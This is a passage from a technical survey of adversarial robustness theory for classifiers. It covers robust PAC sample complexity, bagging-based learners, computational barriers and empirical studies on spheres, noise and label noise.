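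This largest distance is at most a constant times $r$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt r$ if the boundary may have corners. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $r^{1/(d+2)}$. At $r=0.01$ and $d=10$, $r^{1/(d+2)}$ is 0.68, while $\sqrt r$ is 0.1.

The boundary moves further at corners because of the same choice between erasing and retaining. In two dimensions, cutting off a corner to a depth $D$ removes an area of about $D^2$, where the class densities differ by about $D$, so accuracy falls by about $D^3$. It also shortens the boundary by about $D$. Since the attacker can flip predictions within $r$ of the boundary, this reduces the attack-induced error by about $rD$. Cutting deeper therefore lowers the robust error until $D^2$ is about $r$. The proof makes this rigorous in any dimension by removing a ball from the classifier's region and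 showing that the robust error would fall if the region extended too far beyond the Bayes boundary.

A disc shows how smooth boundaries behave. Let inputs be uniform on the unit square, and let $\eta(x)=1/2+R-|x|$, with $|x|$ the distance from the centre and $\eta$ cut off at zero. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 on a disc of radius $R$. Under attack, the best disc has the radius $a$ at which a slightly larger disc would lose as much on class 0 as it gained on class 1:

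$$(a+r)\Big(\tfrac12+a+r-R\Big)=(a-r)\Big(\tfrac12-a+r+R\Big).$$

With $R=0.3$ and $r=0.01$, this gives $a\approx0.282$, so the boundary moves inward by about $1.8r$. If $R$ is below about 0.16, predicting 0 everywhere has a lower robust error than any disc, so it is better under attack to drop the whole region, even though the Bayes classifier would still use it. This doesn't contradict the linear bound, whose constant depends on the shape of the Bayes region.

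Morris and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, where the learner minimizes the robust error on the training set over all ways of labelling its points. For a smooth boundary, the same linear bound holds with high probability, provided the sample covers the space at a scale slightly finer than $r^2$. In two dimensions with $r=0.01$, that requires at least about $10^8$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the two terms of Zhang and colleagues' rate are equal at 10,000. The difference is partly because the new bound controls the boundary everywhere, while the rate concerns an average error. Morris and colleagues attribute another part to their proof technique and expect that a sample dense at scale $r$, here again about 10,000 examples, would be nearly enough.

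## How many samples suffice for any distribution

Zhang, Peng and Yang's rates apply to distributions that meet conditions on smoothness, margin and density, and nobody can check those conditions for photographs. Learning theory also has guarantees that hold for every distribution, but they only ensure that the learner does nearly as well as the best classifier in a fixed class $\mathcal F$. Such a guarantee limits the estimation error but not the unavoidable attack-induced error or the error from restricting the learner to $\mathcal F$, because the error of the best classifier in $\mathcal F$ already includes both.

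### PAC learning and VC dimension

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the sample complexity is the smallest sample size $n$ that suffices for every distribution $P$, given a target error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. A sample size suffices for $P$ if, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, the learned classifier's standard error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in $\mathcal F$.

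Suppose $\mathcal F$ contains all threshold rules on a line, and one of them labels every input correctly. The learner picks any threshold that fits the training sample. This threshold can mislabel only inputs between the true threshold and the nearest training example on one side. Its error can exceed $\varepsilon$ only if no training example falls in a stretch of probability $\varepsilon$ just to the left or just to the right of the true threshold. The chance of this is at most $2(1-\varepsilon)^n\le 2e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to keep the error at or below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 369 examples, however the inputs are distributed.

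For richer classes, the required number of samples depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written $v$. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier for every possible way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds that predict 1 to their right have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label, but none labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Linear classifiers with one weight for each of $d$ coordinates have VC dimension $d$.

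In the realizable case, where some classifier in $\mathcal F$ makes no errors, the sample complexity is of order $(v+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. Without this assumption, in the agnostic case, it is of order $(v+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. A learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors comes close to both rates. The usual explanation is uniform convergence. Once $n$ is large compared with $v$, the training error is close to the true error for all classifiers in the class at once, so the classifier with the fewest training errors has nearly the lowest true error in the class.

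Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, put robust error in place of standard error. The learner knows the perturbation sets, which can be any sets at all, and must achieve

$$\Pr\Big[\mathrm{err}_r(\hat f)\le\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathrm{err}_r(f)+\varepsilon\Big]\ge1-\delta\quad\text{for every distribution }P.$$

In the realizable case, some classifier in $\mathcal F$ now has a robust error of zero.

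An attacker can reduce the number of samples needed as well as increase it. Suppose $\mathcal F$ contains every possible classifier on an infinite set of inputs. Its VC dimension is infinite, so learning without an attacker is impossible. But if an attacker can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers are worth considering. When one of them is always right, a single example shows which. This attacker can still cause large unavoidable error, since the lowest robust error is one half when the labels are evenly split.

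### A class that defeats every proper learner

Uniform convergence can fail for robust error even when the VC dimension is 1. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, both with label 1, whose perturbation sets don't overlap, and build four classifiers:

- $A$ predicts 1 everywhere.
- $B$ predicts 0 at a single point near $x_1$ and 1 elsewhere.
- $C$ predicts 0 at a single point near $x_2$ and 1 elsewhere.
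- $D$ predicts 0 at one point near $x_1$ and one near $x_2$, neither of them used by $B$ or $C$, and 1 elsewhere.

Shattering two points would require two classifiers that both predict 0 at the first point but differ at the second. No two of these classifiers predict 0 at the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. Under attack, though, their errors on $x_1$ and $x_2$ take every possible pattern, since $A$ is right on both inputs, $B$ fails only on $x_1$, $C$ fails only on $x_2$, and $D$ fails on both.

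The same construction works for $k$ inputs with $2^k$ classifiers, and the VC dimension stays at 1. If $k$ is much larger than $n$, the class contains a classifier that withstands every attack on the training sample and fails on every other input, so its robust training error is zero while its true robust error is close to 1.

This alone doesn't prove that learning is impossible, since the learner could pick the classifier that predicts 1 everywhere. Montasser and colleagues therefore start with $3n$ inputs and restrict the class to the classifiers that an attacker can fool on exactly $n$ of them. The distribution is uniform over $2n$ of the inputs, chosen at random. Some classifier in the restricted class is vulnerable only on the other $n$ inputs, so its robust error is zero.

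A proper learner must choose its classifier from the class, and every classifier in the class is vulnerable on $n$ inputs. The learner sees at most $n$ of the distribution's $2n$ inputs. It can choose a classifier that is not vulnerable on those, but at least half of the unseen inputs also belong to the distribution, and the sample does not reveal which ones. On average, at least $n/2$ of the classifier's vulnerable inputs are among the distribution's $2n$, so its average robust error is at least $1/4$. The robust error therefore exceeds $1/8$ with probability at least $1/7$. Montasser and colleagues then join such classes for all values of $n$ into one class that still has VC dimension 1. For this class, no sample size is enough for a proper learner to guarantee low robust error on every distribution.

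An improper learner, which may output a classifier from outside the class, can predict 1 everywhere and get a robust error of zero on all of these distributions. It can build this rule from the thinned class, because a majority vote of any three different classifiers in that class predicts 1 everywhere. The proper learner's error of $1/4$ is still an estimation error. For any one of these distributions, it would vanish once the sample covered all $2n$ inputs, but a better learning rule removes it without more data.

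Linear classifiers behave better. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a result by Cullina and colleagues that an attack doesn't increase their VC dimension. In the worst case, a robust empirical risk minimizer over linear classifiers therefore works about as well as an ordinary one.

### The exponential bound of 2019

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension. In the realizable case, their learner needs a number of examples of order

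$$\frac{v\,v^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{v\,v^*}{\varepsilon}+\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\delta.$$

The dual VC dimension $v^*$ reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every pattern of predictions occurs at some input. For linear classifiers it is of the same order as $v$, but in general it can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$. When $v=10$, this maximum is 2,047, so the bound can be thousands of times the ordinary sample complexity.

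The learner runs the robust empirical risk minimizer on many small parts of the training sample, each with about $v$ examples. It combines the results by boosting, a method that trains classifiers one after another and gives more weight to the cases earlier ones got wrong. The final majority vote is right on every perturbation of every training example. A vote of about $v^*$ classifiers is enough, so it can be rebuilt from about $v\,v^*$ training examples, which is where the product $v\,v^*$ in the bound comes from. A rule that depends on so few examples and still fits all the others rarely fails on new ones.

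For seven years it was unclear whether the exponential factor was a real cost of robustness or a product of this method.

### Voting without the exponential factor

Two preprints from 2026 remove the factor. Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, published in August, reached the optimal order for the realizable case. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri, who credit Montasser with reaching that result slightly earlier, gave a different proof and also an optimal bound for the agnostic case. Both papers use bagging, a 1990s method that trains the same learner on many random parts of the sample and combines the resulting classifiers by vote.

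Let $e^*$ be the lowest robust error in $\mathcal F$. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}_r(\hat f)\le e^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{e^*\,(v+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for two labels, any distribution and any perturbation sets, with a constant $C$ that depends on none of them. When $e^*=0$, only the last term remains, and doubling the sample halves the bound on the estimation error. When $e^*$ is well above zero, the square root dominates and halving the bound takes four times as many examples. Nobody can improve on these orders for all perturbation sets, because an attacker who can't change anything is one of the cases covered, and there the classical lower bounds apply.

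A vote helps because the attacker must find a single perturbed input that fools half of the classifiers at once, instead of just one classifier's weak point. Montasser shows that for a typical example, no perturbation fools more than a small fraction of the minimizers trained on different samples, even though each may have some weak point near that example. In the thinned class above, all classifiers have different weak points.

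### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their method binomial bagging. For each of the $2^n$ subsets $A$ of the $n$ training examples, including the empty one, the learner runs the robust empirical risk minimizer on $A$ and obtains a classifier $h_A$. The score of an input is the fraction of these classifiers that predict 1, and the learner predicts 1 when the score is at least $1/2$. Flipping a fair coin to decide whether to keep each example picks one of these subsets uniformly at random.

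The proof for the realizable case uses a leave-one-out test, which removes one example from the sample, applies binomial bagging to the rest, and attacks the resulting classifier on the removed example. Repeating this for each of the $n$ examples gives $q$, the number of times the attack succeeds. The claim is that $q\le60v$, however large $n$ is.

For each of the $q$ failures, we choose one perturbed input $z_i$ on which the vote was wrong and keep it fixed for the rest of the argument.

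The first count shows that many subsets produce bad classifiers. Of the $2^n$ subsets, half omit example $i$, and their vote was wrong at $z_i$. So at least half of those, a quarter of all subsets, give a classifier that is wrong at $z_i$. This is true for each of the $q$ points, so the average classifier $h_A$ is wrong on at least $q/4$ of them. If fewer than one in sixteen subsets led to $q/5$ or more errors, the average would be below

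$$\tfrac1{16}\,q+\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac q5=\tfrac q4.$$

Hence at least $2^n/16$ subsets give a classifier with $q/5$ or more errors on the fixed points.

The second count shows that no single pattern of errors can occur very often. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $v$ can label $q$ fixed points in at most $(eq/v)^v$ ways when $q\ge v\ge1$. So it produces at most that many patterns of right and wrong answers. One of the patterns with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least

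$$\frac{2^n}{16\,(eq/v)^v}$$

different subsets. But if a subset includes example $i$, the minimizer gets every perturbation of that example right, including $z_i$. Every subset behind this pattern must then omit all of the examples on which the pattern has an error. Leaving out $q/5$ specified examples allows at most $2^{n-q/5}$ subsets.

Putting the two limits together gives

$$2^{q/5}\le16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^v.$$

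The left side grows exponentially in $q$, while the right side grows only polynomially. At $q=60v$ the left side is $4096^v$, which already exceeds the right side, about $16\cdot163^v$. So $q$ is at most $60v$.

A fresh test example is statistically no different from a left-out training example, so the expected robust error of binomial bagging with $n$ training examples is at most $60v/(n+1)$. For $v=10$, about 60,000 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1%. The number needed in practice may be much lower, since the constant 60 was chosen to keep the proof short.

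The proof does not require the robust errors to have a small VC dimension, because once the points $z_i$ are fixed, the attacker has no more choices and only the ordinary VC dimension of the predictions matters. The proof also does not require an individual minimizer to be robust on fresh examples.

A learner with low expected error can still do badly on an occasional sample. To reduce this risk, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to many initial segments of the sample (the first $t$ examples, for a range of $t$) and let the resulting classifiers vote. The agnostic case needs another change because a minimizer may fail on examples it was trained on. The learner averages the scores from the different segments without first rounding each one at $1/2$, since rounding would lose how close the vote was. It holds out about a third of the sample to choose the cut-off above which it predicts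 1.

### How many times the learner must call the minimizer

Running the minimizer on all $2^n$ subsets is infeasible, but a random selection is enough. Montasser's learner draws bootstrap samples, picking training examples at random with replacement. About $v^*+\log(1/\delta)$ bootstrap samples suffice. The 2019 learner needed on the order of $n^v$ calls to the minimizer, then combined the results by boosting, which works one round at a time. Bagging has no sequential step, so many computers can share the work.

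The exponential factor is now in the number of calls instead of the number of examples, and Montasser proves that it is unavoidable for learners that know the class only through the classifiers the minimizer returns. For every $v$ and every sample size, he constructs classes with $v^*=2^{v+1}-1$ on which any learner that makes fewer than $v^*$ calls can have a robust error above $1/5$ with probability at least $1/3$, even though the class contains a classifier with a robust error of zero. At $v=10$, for example, 2,046 calls are not enough.

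In the proof, whenever fewer than $v^*$ classifiers are returned, there are two inputs with different correct labels that none of the classifiers distinguishes. The attacker can move examples of one class to the first input and examples of the other class to the second. Since the learner can't know which input has which label, it is wrong about half the time. Combining the classifiers in a cleverer way doesn't help. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three minimizers can achieve the optimal order.

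The learner needs even more calls if it has no robust minimizer and can only call an ordinary learner. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, shows that the number of calls then grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations allowed per example, and that some such growth is unavoidable.

These results concern the hardest classes. For linear classifiers, $v^*$ is of the same order as $v$, so a moderate number of calls is enough. Adversarial training of a neural network is a rough substitute for one call. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining several adversarially trained networks in the same way, but they leave open whether this would reduce robust error on fresh inputs.

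A proper learner can also benefit from voting if the class contains a classifier that agrees with the majority vote wherever the vote is lopsided enough. Binomial bagging can then output that classifier instead of the vote, but it needs more examples. The thinned class contains no such classifier, because a vote among many classifiers predicts 1 everywhere and every classifier in the class predicts 0 somewhere.

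### Why the Gaussian gap remains

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness has no additional "distribution-free statistical cost". In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, however, one example can be enough for standard accuracy, while robustness takes on the order of $r^2\sqrt d$ examples. Both results are correct because the first concerns how many examples suffice for any distribution, while the second concerns how many are needed in one particular model.

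A distribution-free sample complexity is the number of examples needed for the worst distribution. For linear classifiers with $d=10{,}000$ coordinates and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is of order $d/\varepsilon$, or a million examples if we ignore constants. It has the same order with or without an attacker.

The Gaussian clouds are a far easier distribution, for which ordinary learning needs one example instead of a million. An attack raises the requirement, but even $\sqrt d$ is only 100 here, far below the worst case. An attacker can therefore multiply the number of examples needed for one distribution without raising the number needed for the hardest one.

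Montasser and colleagues noted in 2019 that when the distribution belongs to a known family, learning doesn't require uniform convergence and minimizing training error isn't always the best strategy, even without an attacker. The Gaussian gap is a result about such a family.

The new bounds therefore don't show that robust and ordinary image classification need similar amounts of data. Photographs are also much easier to classify than the worst distribution, at least without an attacker. Yin and colleagues note that VC dimension usually grows with the number of parameters. For a network with millions of weights and 50,000 training images, a bound of order $v/n$ is above 1 and so doesn't limit the error rate.

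### Bounds that depend on the size of the weights

One way around the parameter count is to measure how well a class can fit random noise. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $\ell_r(f;x_i,y_i)$ be the worst loss an attacker can cause on example $i$. The Rademacher complexity of the attacked loss is

$$\mathfrak R=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,\ell_r(f;x_i,y_i)\right].$$

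If the loss is between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class has an average attacked loss that exceeds its average on the training data by at most $2\mathfrak R+3\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.

For linear classifiers attacked on every coordinate, Yin and colleagues prove that this kind of complexity is at least as large as it is without an attacker. If the weights have a bounded Euclidean norm, it also contains a term that grows with the number of coordinates $d$. The term arises because the attacker lowers the score by $r\|w\|_1$ (see the formula for linear classifiers in the Gaussian section), and weights with $\|w\|_2\le1$ can have $\|w\|_1$ as large as $\sqrt d$. The extra complexity is therefore of order $r\sqrt{d/n}$, but only of order $r/\sqrt n$ if instead $\|w\|_1\le1$.

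How much the extra term matters depends on the scale of the inputs. If a typical coordinate is about 1 in size, inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and the complexity without an attacker is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The attack then increases the complexity by only a fraction of order $r$. The extra term matters much more when inputs are short, for example when each has length 1 whatever $d$ is, but the attacker can still change every coordinate by $r$.

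Yin and colleagues prove that dimension dependence also appears for neural networks. In their experiments, the gap between robust test error and robust training error grew with the number of input coordinates, and penalizing the sum of absolute weights reduced this gap. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the linear analysis to other ways of measuring perturbations and determines exactly when the additional dimension term appears.

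All of these bounds rely on uniform convergence, so the earlier example limits what they can show. A large Rademacher complexity means that some classifier in the class has a large gap between training and test error, but not that the learner will choose that classifier or that a vote would have the same gap.

### Slightly weaker attackers

Several researchers have asked whether a slightly weaker guarantee removes these difficulties. In learning with tolerance, the attacker has radius $r$, but the learner's robust error only has to match the lowest robust error in $\mathcal F$ at the larger radius $(1+\gamma)r$. For the threshold at $1/2$ with $r=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.1$, this raises the benchmark robust error from 0.10 to 0.11.

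Earlier bounds for this setting were nearly linear in the VC dimension but also grew with the number of input coordinates or a similar measure of dimension. Montasser's result removes that dependence and needs no tolerance. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a proof by other researchers that tolerance does not make proper learning possible in general, even for classes of VC dimension 1.

Under another relaxation, probabilistic robustness, a classifier fails on an example only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of the allowed perturbations fool it. The construction with isolated points labelled 0 no longer works under this definition, but a slightly modified one does. In the modified version, all classifiers in the class share a wrongly labelled region that makes up exactly the fraction $\rho$ of each perturbation set, so this region alone never counts as a failure. Each classifier then adds small regions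 of its own around some of the inputs, which push the fraction just above $\rho$ there. The shared region doesn't increase the VC dimension because it is the same for all classifiers, and proper learners fail for the same reason as before.

### When the data suffice but the computation doesn't

The theorems on bagging bound the number of examples and calls, but not the time each call takes. Finding the classifier with the fewest robust errors may be intractable. In that case, the learner can't find a robust classifier in reasonable time, even though one exists and the training sample contains enough information to identify it. This failure is part of the optimization error in the decomposition of robust error.

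Bubeck and colleagues, whose work Yin and colleagues discuss, gave such an explanation for adversarial examples in 2018. They used the statistical query model, in which a learner can ask for approximate averages over the distribution but can't see individual examples. Many practical algorithms, including versions of gradient descent, can work with such averages.

Cryptography gives a more concrete example. Suppose every input contains its label twice. One copy is unencrypted and sits in a single coordinate, which the attacker can overwrite. The other is encrypted and spread over many coordinates, with enough redundancy to survive the attack. An ordinary learner reads the unencrypted copy and never makes a mistake on clean inputs. Someone who knows the key can decrypt the other copy and classify correctly even under attack. The training examples may determine the key, but if the encryption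 is secure, no efficient algorithm can extract it from them. A learner with limited computing time then has a high robust error, and neither more examples nor a better model class would reduce it.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) constructs tasks of this type from standard cryptographic assumptions. In some, an efficient robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn it. In others, robust classification is possible only with unlimited computing power. These tasks are artificial, and they are not evidence that classifying photographs is hard for similar reasons. As a partial converse, the paper proves that anyone who found a natural task with this property could use it to build cryptographic tools.

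## How ordinary training leaves errors close to test inputs

Unlike the learners in the previous section, which all look for a classifier that withstands the attacker, ordinary training lowers the average loss on clean examples without computing any perturbations. The networks it produces often have a very low standard error, yet an attacker can find an error close to almost any test input. Whether more data would remove these errors depends on how they arise.

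### Two concentric spheres

As in the earlier Gaussian cloud, a set of errors can have a tiny probability and still lie close to most inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), using data simple enough to describe exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The inner sphere (radius 1) is class 0, and the outer sphere (radius 1.3) is class 1.

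"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and was trained on 50 million examples, using each example only once. It made no errors on 20 million test points. It was then attacked with a version of PGD that returns the input to its own sphere after every step, so that the true class never changes. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

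A classifier that only checks whether an input is longer than 1.15 withstands this attack at every radius. The optimal robust error is therefore zero, and all of the network's robust error is excess. (An attacker who could leave the sphere would need only $r=0.15$ to merge each inner point with the outer point in the same direction.)

Errors can be both rare and close to test inputs because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point we choose as the north pole. On a globe of radius 1, the polar cap that covers 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the plane of the equator. In 500 dimensions, the height of a random point has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{500}\approx0.045$, so the cap with 1% of the surface begins at height $2.33\times0.045\approx0.10$. A typical point has a height near zero, which puts it only about 0.10 from the cap.

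No other set of the same size is farther from the average point than a cap. If a classifier errs on a fraction $q$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is therefore at most about

$$\frac{\bar\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\bar\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $q$.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this bound with 60 trained networks, covering three architectures, five training set sizes (1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 100,000 and unlimited) and four random starts for each combination. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure on a million test points, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest value the bound allows. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed the same curve as a much simpler one.

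The first network's errors, however, were closer to test inputs than the geometry requires. If they were as far away as possible, an average distance of 0.18 would correspond to about 30 errors per million points, but the network made none in 20 million. A low standard error limits how far away the errors can be, but they can be much closer than that limit.

### Too few examples or the wrong model

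One objection to reading this as a shortage of data is that the network may simply be the wrong kind of model for spheres. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a "quadratic network", whose hidden units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation $z$ of the input, it predicts class 1 when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2>1.$$

The second model classifies every point correctly if and only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. Training on the same 50 million examples as the first network brought all 500 coefficients into this range, so the data that left the first network open to attack were enough for a better-suited model. The first network's average distance to an error also levelled off near 0.18 while it was still training on fresh examples, which suggests that more examples would not have helped it much.

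Sample size still matters for the quadratic network. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on only a million examples, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the range. They estimate its error rate without an attack at $10^{-20}$. (A figure caption gives 394 coefficients and $10^{-11}$.) This failure is much better evidence of estimation error, because the architecture can represent a perfect classifier and training finds one when given more data.

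Many wrong coefficients can still give almost perfect accuracy. Suppose half are 1.2 and half are 0.4. All 500 are outside the range, but their average is 0.8. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is about 0.8 and the prediction is right. An error requires at least three quarters of the squared length to be in the 1.2 group, which is about eight standard deviations from the mean. An attacker can reach this threshold by rotating the point 15 degrees, which moves it only 0.26.

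A narrower model would fail in a similar way with any amount of training data. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that, in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that ignores 62% of the coordinates can still have an error rate of about $10^{-14}$. An attacker can make this classifier misclassify an outer point by shifting the point's length into the coordinates it ignores.

The training objective can also cause errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network from perfect coefficients, continued training reduced the average loss, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, even if it creates errors at rare ones.

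The bound explains less for real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of MNIST whose average distance from an image is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. The error rate alone therefore can't explain why the errors were so close.

### Errors under random noise

Random noise gives a better prediction of where the nearest error lies. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a correctly classified image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Suppose the decision boundary near the image is flat and lies at a distance $D$. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single Gaussian variable with standard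 deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. If the classifier mislabels a fraction $q$ of the noisy copies, then $q=\bar\Phi(D/\sigma)$, and so

$$D=\sigma\,\bar\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

With noise of $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The same noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by about $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.54$. An attacker needs a change less than one twentieth as large, because all of it goes toward the boundary.

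The formula fails if the errors have a different shape. A classifier could also mislabel about 1% of the noisy copies while making no errors within 5.71 of the clean image. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the formula describes trained networks.

Ford and colleagues tested networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error and measure its distance $D$. Most images were close to the predicted line, $D=2.33\sigma$. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

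In one example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at $\sigma=0.08$. The formula predicts an error with this label at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. The noise errors for one label are therefore a poor predictor of the distance to errors with other labels.

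A version of this result needs no assumption about the boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $\sigma\,\bar\Phi^{-1}(q)$ of an error, for any classifier and any $q$ below one half. This limit applies to distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to it.

Ford and colleagues report one clear exception, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which resists small perturbations much better than an ordinary network but does no better under random noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its boundary being far from flat, which fits the thresholding filters that such networks learn.

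Too little data and real ambiguity in noisy images could both raise $q$, so the relation alone does not identify the cause of the errors. One experiment suggests that limited data is one cause. After training on CIFAR-10 images with noise at $\sigma=0.15$, a network correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of test images with the same noise. Much of the 22.5% test error is probably avoidable, because people label noisy images considerably better than networks do, though even the ideal classifier might make some errors on new noisy images.

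### Mislabelled training examples

Nearby errors can also come from wrong training labels. A large network can fit every label in its training set, including wrong ones, and still have a low standard error, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, show why such a network may still be vulnerable to attack. When a network fits a mislabelled example, it misclassifies at least that point. An attacker can then cause an error on any test input of the same true class within distance $r$ by moving it onto that point.

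Suppose the inputs form 100 equally likely clusters, each no wider than $r$ and each belonging to one class. The training labels are wrong 1% of the time, while test labels are always right. Consider a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training points. Its standard error is zero if no single point has positive probability. But one mislabelled example makes its whole cluster vulnerable, so with $n$ training examples the expected robust error is

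$$1-\Big(1-\frac{0.01}{100}\Big)^n.$$

This is about 10% with 1,000 examples and 63% with 10,000. With 76,000, there is at least a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled example, in which case the robust error is 100%. If the clusters are far enough apart, a learner that takes the majority label in each cluster would have almost no robust error. The robust error is therefore all excess, yet it grows with the sample because ordinary training fits more wrong labels.

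Sanyal and colleagues prove that any classifier that fits all its training labels has errors close to test inputs, under certain conditions. Their theorem requires a limited number of small balls that together hold much of the probability. Each ball must contain inputs of only one class and have enough probability to receive a mislabelled training example.

The researchers tested the mechanism on an artificial problem with two classes, each consisting of one MNIST digit plus random noise. They flipped some of the 4,000 training labels and trained a network to fit all of them. With a noise variance of 1, the network fitted every label, and the standard error stayed near zero over a range of flip rates while the robust error rose sharply. With a very small noise variance, the network couldn't fit the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low. In a two-dimensional projection of the network's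 internal representation, most adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. There were far fewer adversarial examples early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

Robust training fits fewer wrong labels, but the effect can be modest. Sanyal and colleagues randomized the labels of 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images (15%). An ordinary network fitted the entire training set, while an adversarially trained one missed 997 examples, 994 of which had randomized labels. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted most of the random labels.

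Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, remove the conditions on the balls. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $r/2$ needed to cover all possible inputs, and let $\nu$ be the fraction of wrong training labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits the training set has a robust error of at least $1/4$ once

$$n\ge\frac{8N}{\nu}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

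This number is enormous in high dimensions. Covering all possible MNIST images at $r=0.2$ takes $5^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{548}$. (Paleka and Sanyal's rougher estimate of the sample size is $10^{784}$.) The bound can be much more useful if many inputs lie in a small region, since one can apply it to that region alone.

A general proof that fitting noisy labels causes robust error has to assume a large sample. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, Paleka and Sanyal show that some classifier can fit $1.01^d$ noisy examples, where $d$ is the dimension, and still have a robust error near zero. At $d=3{,}072$, that is about 20 trillion examples. The training points are so far apart that the classifier can be wrong in a small region around each mislabelled point, and very few test inputs will be close enough for an attack to move them into one of these regions.

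Yet Sanyal and colleagues saw a strong effect on MNIST with tens of thousands of examples, so real networks must create larger wrong regions than fitting the labels requires. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with inputs that lie on a line in a plane. One kind of classifier fits each wrong label with a tiny interval on the line. Another uses a T-shaped region that touches the line only at the mislabelled point but spreads out just above it. Both have almost no standard error, but an attacker who can move inputs off the line can push many of them into the top of the T. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, without proof, that networks with one hidden layer are vulnerable to label noise at sample sizes polynomial in the input dimension and the number of neurons.

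The kind of mislabelling also matters. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) using labels from human annotators, who got about 9% and 40% of them wrong, respectively. Random errors at the same rates raised the robust error more than the human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People mostly mislabelled unusual images, which probably have few test images nearby.

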